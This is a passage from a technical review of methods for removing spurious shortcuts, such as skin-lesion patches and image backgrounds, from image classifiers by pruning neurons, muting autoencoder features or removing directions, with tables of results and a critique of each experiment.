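| DFR | ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| DFR | ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% → 76% | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| DFR | ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| PruSC | ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% → 73% | 65% | 0.40 → 0.18 |

On the skin lesions, DFR removed four fifths of the ResNet-18's last-layer weights, but the neurons it kept focused on patches about as much as before. Le and colleagues infer that DFR changes how the classifier combines neurons but does not eliminate the learned spurious correlations.

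This is right about the features, but the decision may still have become independent of the patch. Suppose a patch raises one neuron's activation by 2 and another's by 1. If their weight differences are −1 and +2, the patch changes the margin by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Both neurons respond to the patch and affect the output, but their contributions cancel. An average spurious score ignores the weights, so it can't distinguish this classifier from one that relies heavily on patches.

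The comparison with PruSC also indicates that the score is a poor guide to how well a repair works. PruSC more than halved the average score and DFR hardly changed it, but their worst-group accuracies differ by only 2 points. Measuring the concept effect before and after each repair would show whether PruSC made the classifier less sensitive to patches than DFR did.

The two vision transformers (ViT-B/16) suggest that auditing a classifier by looking for suspicious neurons can miss a shortcut. Le and colleagues found no clear set of patch neurons in the one trained on skin lesions. Its heatmaps were spread across the image, so its average score was only 0.23. But its worst-group accuracy was 16%, compared with 37% for the ResNet-18. Some of its attention heads linked the lesion to the patch, which suggests that the network mixed the two kinds of information before the last layer.

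### Did retraining remove the shortcut?

An earlier paper gives accuracy for every group, which makes it easier to judge what retraining changed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to a ResNet-50:

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
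| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

For the birds, accuracy rose on the unusual combinations of bird and background and fell slightly on the usual ones. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds and from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds. We would expect this pattern if the classifier relied less on the background than before.

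The skin-lesion results are much harder to interpret. Before retraining, the classifier recognised malignant lesions equally often with and without a patch, so its accuracy provides no evidence that patches caused it to miss cancers. After retraining, it recognised them 13 percentage points more often with a patch. If it had learned to ignore patches, the two rates should be about the same.

The way the researchers built the data may explain this. They had no malignant images with patches, so they pasted patches into some, including 60 in the set used for retraining. The classifier could have learned to treat traces of the pasting as evidence of cancer. If so, retraining replaced one shortcut with another, and the 98.6% exaggerates how well the classifier would work on real patients. Pasting patches into benign images as well would test this.

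The paper also examined individual neurons on the skin data, where DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. Some of the discarded neurons focused on patches or image borders. Some of the neurons it kept were mixed. One focused on the lesion when there was no patch, but on the patch when there was one. Removing such a neuron would deprive the classifier of information about the lesion, but if it is kept, the patch can still influence the classifier. The evidence for these types is a handful of activation maps, which don't show how common each type is or how much it contributes to the margin.

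### Removing the patch's connections

The later experiments by Le and colleagues also suggest that the network uses some of the same parts to process patches and lesions. The researchers froze the ResNet-18's weights and learned which connections to keep, using the training images that remained after they excluded benign lesions with patches. These images contained no patches, so connections that only detected patches had no use.

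Silencing the flagged neurons greatly weakened the shortcut, and the network then treated images with and without patches almost alike. It recognised 45% to 49% of malignant lesions with a patch, up from 37%. But it became worse at detecting malignant lesions without a patch, recognising about 49% of them, down from 57%.

Le and colleagues conclude that the removed connections carried information about both patches and malignancy. This is plausible, but removing a large part of any network may reduce accuracy on the class it already classifies worst. They could test this by learning a second mask of the same size on all the training data. If accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch falls just as much with that mask, the damage comes from pruning in general.

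Learning a mask is also a form of training, so the effect of such a removal does not come only from the missing connections. When Le and colleagues instead left benign lesions without patches out of the training data, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%. They interpret this as the loss of a component that encodes benign lesions. However, the remaining patch-free images were all malignant, so learning the mask could also have trained the network to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. This does not fully explain the results either, because accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to 62%. Silencing a set of connections directly and comparing the effect with that of silencing other sets would be a better test of what the set does in the original network.

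### Choosing neurons by the classifier's mistakes

Another approach is to look for neurons that are unusually active when the classifier is wrong. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, do this without naming any concept or marking any region. For every class and every penultimate neuron, they calculate

difference = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images

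For each class, NeuronTune subtracts a neuron's median activation on correctly classified images from its median on misclassified ones. If a neuron's median is 1.2 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones, the difference is 0.9. Misclassified waterbirds are often on land, so a neuron that detects forest would tend to have a positive difference. NeuronTune silences every neuron with a positive difference for any class, then refits the last layer on data with the same number of images per class.

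This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious concept is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 83.1%. Refitting the last layer without silencing any neurons gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA. Silencing therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA.

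These gains are far larger than those from pruning flagged neurons, but they don't show that the silenced neurons encode spurious concepts. In a two-class task, a landbird gets misclassified because the neurons that favour "waterbird" are too active. Webbed feet are real evidence of a waterbird, but a neuron that detects them will probably be more active on misclassified landbirds than on correctly classified ones, so NeuronTune may silence it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron they call biased may also represent attributes that aren't spurious. Silencing the same number of random neurons before refitting would show how much the choice of neurons matters.

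The result depends heavily on which images are used to choose the neurons. When Zheng and colleagues chose them on the training images instead of separate validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0%, lower than with no silencing. They suggest that the network had memorised patterns in its training data, so its mistakes on those images are a poor basis for choosing neurons.

Partial silencing did not help. In a variant of the CelebA experiment that also used validation images for refitting, worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with no reduction, 71.5% when Zheng and colleagues kept 20% of each chosen activation, and 87.3% when they set those activations to zero. This is probably because the refitted layer can undo any partial reduction. If an activation shrinks to a fifth, a weight five times as large restores its original contribution, but no weight can restore an activation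 of zero. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how much signal the neurons carried in the original classifier, where the weights stay fixed.

Their theoretical analysis gives another reason not to equate better accuracy with a weaker shortcut. In a simplified linear model whose output is the sum of a core part, from the object, and a spurious part, they prove that their method moves the core weight closer to its ideal value but leaves the spurious weight unchanged. Suppose a waterbird on land gets +1 from the bird and −1.5 from the background, so the total is −0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. If refitting doubles the bird's contribution to +2, the total becomes +0.5 and the prediction is correct. The background still lowers the score by 1.5, so refitting has removed none of its effect.

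### Choosing which neurons to keep

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on neurons to find out what they respond to. MIT CSAIL tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appears against a particular background, such as snow or jungle, and the test images scramble these pairings. MAIA's task was to find final-layer neurons that predict a single breed regardless of the background.

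Here the agent selects neurons to keep, whereas the usual procedure selects neurons to silence. The agent therefore doesn't need a complete list of spurious neurons, which neither labels nor heatmaps have supplied. This tests whether the selected neurons are sufficient. If they can identify the breeds against scrambled backgrounds, the classifier doesn't need the others. But success would not show that any particular discarded neuron had carried the shortcut, because many of them may be silent, redundant or useful for recognising dogs.

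An experimenter could find out which discarded neurons carry the shortcut by adding them back in groups, keeping the original weights, and measuring how much each group increases the effect of changing the background. A group that restores most of the effect carries most of the shortcut, regardless of how its neurons are labeled.

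## Silencing learned features, directions or weights instead of neurons

Pruning flagged neurons probably achieved so little partly because a single neuron is often the wrong thing to remove. Some neurons respond to more than one feature, like the one Le and colleagues found to respond to both lesions and patches. Researchers have therefore tried removing combinations of neurons, or choosing which filters to delete based on the concept they represent.

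### Why a mixed neuron cannot be silenced cleanly

A hypothetical classifier has two penultimate neurons, A and B, and its margin (malignant minus benign) is A − 2B plus a constant. A coloured patch raises both neurons by 1, so it lowers the margin by 1. Blue veins, which we assume are a real sign of malignancy, raise A by 1 and lower B by 1, so they raise the margin by 3.

| Intervention | Effect of the patch | Effect of the veins |
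| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | +3 |
| A held constant | −2 | +2 |
| B held constant | +1 | +1 |
| Both held constant | 0 | 0 |
| Shared movement of A and B removed | 0 | +3 |

Holding A constant doubles the patch's effect, because A was offsetting part of B's contribution. Holding B constant reverses the patch's effect and removes two thirds of the veins' effect. The shortcut disappears only when both neurons are held constant, and the veins' effect disappears with it. Choosing a different constant wouldn't help, because any constant discards the same information.

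The last row works because the patch moves the two neurons together, while the veins raise one and lower the other. Subtracting the average of the two changes from each neuron cancels the patch's effect and leaves the veins' effect intact. A weighted combination of neurons, such as this average, is called a direction, and several directions together span a subspace.

The result is this clean only because the two movements are perpendicular. If the veins raised A by 1 and left B unchanged, the removal would change their effect on the margin from +1 to +1.5.

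### How common mixed neurons are

The standard example of a mixed neuron is one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) describes this neuron and concludes that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. This view led many researchers to study learned features instead.

Evidence from 2026, mostly from language models, points the other way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

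The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Improving the architecture, without changing the model size or training data, raised the share to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata blames the original design for the mixing, not a shortage of neurons. If this is right, flagged neurons in an older classifier may be much more mixed than those in a newer one.

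*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

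Silencing a neuron on every image removes both its response to patches and its response to veins, even if the two never occur in the same image. This can happen even when the neuron has a single, easily described function. For example, a neuron that detects blue areas responds to both blue patches and blue veins.

A decision may depend on many neurons, even if each one is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5%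 in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

Learned features may have no advantage over neurons here. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. None of this work was on image classifiers with shortcuts, so an experimenter should check how much the flagged neurons in their own classifier respond to things other than the shortcut.

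### Muting the features of a sparse autoencoder

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tried the alternative on shortcuts in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They inserted a sparse autoencoder between the penultimate layer and the classification layer, and left the classifier's own weights unchanged. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record the penultimate activations.
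2. Train the autoencoder to turn each list of activations into a longer list of features, and to rebuild the original list from them.
3. On a few annotated images, calculate the correlation between each feature's activation and the presence of the spurious concept.
4. Set the most correlated features to zero, rebuild the activations from the rest, and pass them to the classification layer.

The autoencoder's training minimises

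loss = average squared reconstruction error + 0.7 × average sum of the features' absolute activations

The second term penalizes using many features at once. This makes the autoencoder more likely to learn separate features for patches and veins, even if the classifier's neurons mix them, but doesn't guarantee it.

The table compares worst-group accuracy after muting 1% of the features with accuracy after last-layer retraining (DFR). The number of labels is the number of annotated images from each of the four groups.

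| Network and data | Original | Muting, 25 labels | Muting, 200 labels | DFR, 25 labels | DFR, 200 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |

The 41-point gain on skin lesions is far larger than the 3 points Le and colleagues gained by pruning neurons, although the networks differ. Muting also needs few labels. With 25 labeled images per group, last-layer retraining made the ResNet-50 worse on ISIC, probably because 100 images are too few to fit a new layer with thousands of weights.

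Muting worked less well in AlexNet, where it gained 21 to 31 points on Waterbirds, depending on the number of labels, while retraining gained 36 to 38. Ahsan and colleagues observe that the number of labels hardly affects results when specific features clearly encode the shortcut, as in the ResNet-50 trained on ISIC. AlexNet probably spreads the background over more features, or encodes it in the same features as the birds.

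They also tried annotating images of only one class. For ISIC, they used 25 benign lesions with a patch and 25 without, and worst-group accuracy still reached 74.3%. This is some evidence that the features detect patches rather than benign lesions. A feature for benign lesions would correlate with patches in the full ISIC collection, but not in a sample where every lesion is benign.

### Did the muted features carry the shortcut?

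The four test groups are equally large, so the average accuracy gives a rough check on the group results. With 25 labels per group, the ResNet-50's average accuracy on ISIC rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. This 11.4-point rise means the four groups' accuracies rose by a total of 45.6 points. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose by 41.4 points, so the other three groups gained a net 4.2 points combined.

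This pattern fits a weaker shortcut better than a general shift towards predicting "malignant". But gains and losses in the other three groups could have cancelled out, so the accuracy for each group would be better evidence.

Accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first features, then stayed about level until they had muted more than 70%. They interpret this as a stable separation between shortcut features and core features. The plateau may instead arise because the penalty on feature activations can leave many features silent on every image. If two thirds of them are silent, a long plateau is unsurprising and provides little evidence of separation.

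Counting the active features or muting random sets of them would help decide between these explanations. Ahsan and colleagues compare their method only with other repairs and don't report results for random sets.

Another control is to pass the activations through the autoencoder without muting anything. The autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, and the penalty tends to shrink them, which can change predictions even when nothing is muted. Suppose the margin is 1 plus the neurons' contributions, which add up to −1.2 for a malignant lesion with a patch. The margin is then −0.2, so the classifier wrongly predicts "benign". If rebuilding shrinks every contribution by 20%, they add up to −0.96 and the margin becomes 0.04, which corrects the prediction without any muting.

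The sharp initial rise in accuracy is some evidence against this explanation if the curve starts from rebuilt activations with nothing muted, because the gain would then come from the muting.

The arithmetic for penultimate neurons also makes a more direct test possible. If the decoder simply adds up weighted features, as is usual, then feature j contributes

hⱼ × (d₁Dⱼ₁ + d₂Dⱼ₂ + … + dₙDⱼₙ)

to the margin. Here hⱼ is the feature's activation, Dⱼᵢ is how much one unit of the feature adds to neuron i, and dᵢ is that neuron's weight difference. Replacing hⱼ with its average change when a patch is added gives the feature's part of the concept effect. The features' parts add up to the total, apart from whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A large remainder would mean that the autoencoder itself had lost much of the patch's signal.

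### Removing a direction

To remove a direction v, the experimenter replaces the list of activations a with

a − v × [v · (a − m)]

Here v has length 1 and m is the average activation on images without the artefact. The dot product v · (a − m) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives how far the image has moved from m along v. The operation applies mean replacement to a direction instead of a neuron.

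In the penultimate layer, editing the weights has the same effect. In the example with neurons A and B, changing the weight differences from 1 and −2 to 1.5 and −1.5 removes the patch's effect and preserves the veins' effect of 3. After that, only the constant may need adjusting. Last-layer retraining can do something similar by setting weights so that the patch's effects on different neurons cancel.

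If v points along the average change in activation that a patch causes, removing v from the penultimate layer of any network removes 100% of the average concept effect on the images used to compute that average. This is because it removes all of the activation change that affects the average margin. Passing the test therefore doesn't support a causal claim about a direction fitted this way, since it can't fail, whereas a flagged neuron can fail by removing, for example, only 3% of the effect.

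A perfect share therefore does not show that the network represents patches separately from everything else. It is more informative to measure how far the patch still moves the margin on individual new images, and how much the removal affects images without a patch.

### SpuFix and Spurious ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) looked for spurious directions in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they multiplied each penultimate activation by its weight for that class, so the products add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of these products that vary most across the class's training images.

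This differs from Singla and Feizi's score for flagging neurons, which depends on a neuron's average contribution. A bird feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so it has little effect on the average. But it does produce variation within the class, and the analysis found a component for feeders, which the five neurons with the highest average contribution had missed.

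A person looked at ten components per class, each shown with example images, heatmaps and a synthetic picture that activated it. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 230 classes.

SpuFix, their repair, subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class's logit whenever that contribution is positive:

new logit = old logit − max(contribution, 0)

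For one photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird, the contribution was 5.6, so removing it lowers the "hummingbird" logit by 5.6. A negative contribution stays as it is. The other logits do not change, so feeders can still count as evidence for another class.

For testing, they assembled Spurious ImageNet, which contains 75 real photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Every photograph shows the feature without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car, yet at least two of four classifiers predict the object. The score is the AUC that Dreyer and colleagues later used for "Ox", but computed from predicted probabilities and averaged over the 100 classes.

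| Network | AUC before SpuFix | AUC after SpuFix | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ViT-L/14 based on CLIP | 0.912 | 0.914 | 2% |

The robust ResNet-50 in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the components lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet. They argue that some of this loss is desirable, because the object is not visible in several of the newly misclassified test images.

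Singla and Feizi's robust network gained nearly as much as the other robust network, rising from 0.651 to 0.764, although it was not used to select the test photographs. This makes it less likely that the other network's gain was inflated by using its own component scores to help select them.

For the other networks, SpuFix searches for a direction that varies together with the original component across the training images. The gains are small, even though ConvNeXt-L had plenty of room to improve, so the matched directions probably capture only part of that network's response to the spurious features. The CLIP-based network already relied less on these features, but removing the matched directions still made almost no difference.

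### Finding directions from the classifier's mistakes

SpuFix needs a person to recognise a spurious component. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, tried to find such components without concept labels. They cut images into pieces and described the activations of each piece as a non-negative combination of ten vectors. On Waterbirds, one vector might stand for sea and another for feathers.

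They then took each misclassified image and changed its activations in the direction that corrects the prediction. A vector gets a high score for "waterbird" if this step adds it to waterbirds the classifier missed and removes it from landbirds the classifier mistook for waterbirds. If the step adds "sea" to 80% of the first group and removes it from 50% of the second, the score is the average, 0.65. They treated any vector that scored above 0.55 as a bias.

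The experiment includes the random control that the autoencoder study lacks. Across ten trained networks, suppressing an average of about four vectors raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random vectors gave 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, compared with 45.4% for random vectors.

The Waterbirds difference is convincing, but the CelebA one isn't, because the random results had a spread of 17.9 points. The paper calls its spreads standard errors, but ten percentages can't have a standard error that large, so they are presumably standard deviations. If so, the advantage over random vectors on CelebA is only about 1.5 standard errors.

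The method failed on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where each digit usually has its own colour. Worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.0% when the images used for the search had the same bias as the training data. Random suppression lowered it to 11.1%, so a comparison with random suppression alone would have made the method look beneficial. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were too closely mixed to separate.

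The score has the same weakness as NeuronTune's. Only a linear layer follows the activations, so with two classes the correcting step always moves them forwards or backwards along the difference between the classes' weight vectors. The search therefore finds features that raise the "waterbird" score and are often absent from the waterbirds the classifier mislabels, whether or not those features are spurious. On Waterbirds, high-scoring vectors mostly showed background. On CelebA, they showed features such as hair length and eye make-up, and none of the vectors correlated strongly with the annotated gender.

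### Pruning the filters that serve a watermark

Danek and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, used a subspace to decide which filters to delete permanently. They rotated the 512 channels of a middle layer in VGG-16 and split them into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each. Because rotation loses no information, the four parts add up exactly to the original activations, which avoids the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

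For the ImageNet class "carton", one subspace responded to watermarks from stock photographs. A pruning procedure set this subspace to zero and calculated how much each filter in the network still contributed to the prediction. Filters that mainly helped detect the watermark scored low, so the procedure deleted them early. After each round, it stopped zeroing the subspace, retrained the network for two passes through the data, and zeroed the subspace again before the next round. The final network has fewer filters, and the subspace is no longer set to zero.

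They tested this on two pairs of classes, with watermarks equally common in both classes of each test set. For cartons and dugongs (a sea mammal), the method led to fewer misclassified watermarked dugongs than ordinary pruning did. It brought no significant improvement for crates and packets, where the classifier recognised only about 60% of watermarked packets even before pruning.

Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that a network which depends heavily on watermarks may learn to encode them elsewhere during retraining. That is plausible, since crates and packets look alike and the network has little else to distinguish them by. But the filters left after pruning may already have encoded the watermark before retraining. Measuring the watermark's effect on the margin immediately before and after each round of retraining would distinguish the two explanations.

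Repeating the experiment with each of the other three subspaces would also be useful, because a subspace with 128 dimensions is a quarter of the layer and can hold much more than watermarks.

### Correcting only the images that need it

Removing a direction from every image can do a classifier great harm. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) removed the directions for plasters, skin markings and light reflections from skin-lesion classifiers. They then tried to limit the damage by removing directions only when a detector found an artefact, or only when the classifier predicted a diagnosis associated with one. The table gives accuracy on images without the artefacts and on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

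| Network and test images | Original | Always remove | Remove if artefact detected | Remove if associated diagnosis predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
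| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 59.8% | 65.7% |

Constant removal cut EfficientNet-B0's F1 score on clean images from 82.0% to 8.5%. Its accuracy and F1 after removal are what one would expect from a classifier that gives every lesion the most common of eight diagnoses.

This happens because clean images also vary along the artefact directions. For example, photographs with pale skin or white spots strongly activated the direction for reflections. Removing the direction removes this information too, as in the example where the veins' effect changed from 1 to 1.5.

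The good results of conditional removal on clean images are weak evidence about the shortcut, because any method that leaves those images alone will preserve accuracy on them. The results on images with reflections matter more, and they are mixed. With the artefact detector, accuracy fell by 4 points in the ResNet-18 and rose by 7.5 in VGG-16, far less than the 37-point gain from constant removal. The detector probably missed many of the reflections. Using the predicted diagnosis as the condition improved all three networks.

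Conditional removal repairs the classifier but isn't a clean ablation, because a patch that triggers the correction influences the output through the detector as well as through the original network. Comparing the same lesion with and without a patch therefore measures how the whole repaired system behaves. A hospital would want to know this, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the original shortcut ran through the direction.

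### When the direction represents something else

Researchers name a direction after the images they used to find it, and the name can be as misleading as a neuron's label. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear decoders for 148 concepts, such as "horse", on activations from a ResNet-50. They collected images that a decoder wrongly classified as containing a horse, and used these as the examples of horses for training a second decoder. Its training images contained no horses. Across all concepts, decoders trained this way were still correct 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the normal ones and 50% for guessing. They therefore achieved about three quarters of the normal decoders' accuracy above chance.

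The two kinds of decoder also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Some of the overlap may arise because both decoders were trained with the same 50 images as examples without the concept. Still, a decoder for horses clearly also learns a good deal about their surroundings, such as fields and fences.

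In skin lesion classification, a patch direction learned from the raw ISIC collection would partly represent "benign", so removing it would also damage the diagnosis. An experimenter might then conclude that the shortcut and the medical evidence are inseparable.

Using image pairs reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to images and compared the resulting changes in activation with two directions for reflections. The average similarity was 0.62 for a direction calculated from pairs and 0.47 for one calculated from different images in the dataset. Even the direction from pairs is far from a perfect match, partly because the same reflection changes the activations differently in different photographs.

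A concept bottleneck classifier first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from these scores alone, so a user can delete a spurious concept by name. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports that this is not enough if the list is incomplete or the scores are entangled. For example, deleting "water background" achieves little if the score for "webbed feet" also rises whenever there is water in the picture. The paper's method therefore adds a round of retraining on rebalanced data, and it significantly outperformed earlier concept-based methods.

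Even when removing features works, a much simpler intervention may work as well. SHIFT, a 2024 method, edits text classifiers by removing features that a person has judged irrelevant. In its main test, a classifier had to tell nurses from professors by their biographies after training on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Ablating 55 autoencoder features raised its accuracy on balanced data from 63% to 88.5%.

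A later reanalysis found that 10 of these 55 features came from the start of the network, where each feature can only represent individual words or parts of words. Ablating only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 76% in the worst group when all 55 were ablated. Ablating the other 45 gave a similar overall accuracy, 84%, but only 58.5% in the worst group. Deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" from the training texts, then training a new classifier, gave 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group.

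Like such a word, a coloured patch in an image is easy to find and delete. Nauta and colleagues already had an editor that replaced patches with skin, so anyone proposing to mute patch features should compare the result with editing the images. The beam direction of a chest X-ray would be a harder test, since it affects the whole picture and nobody can simply paint it out.
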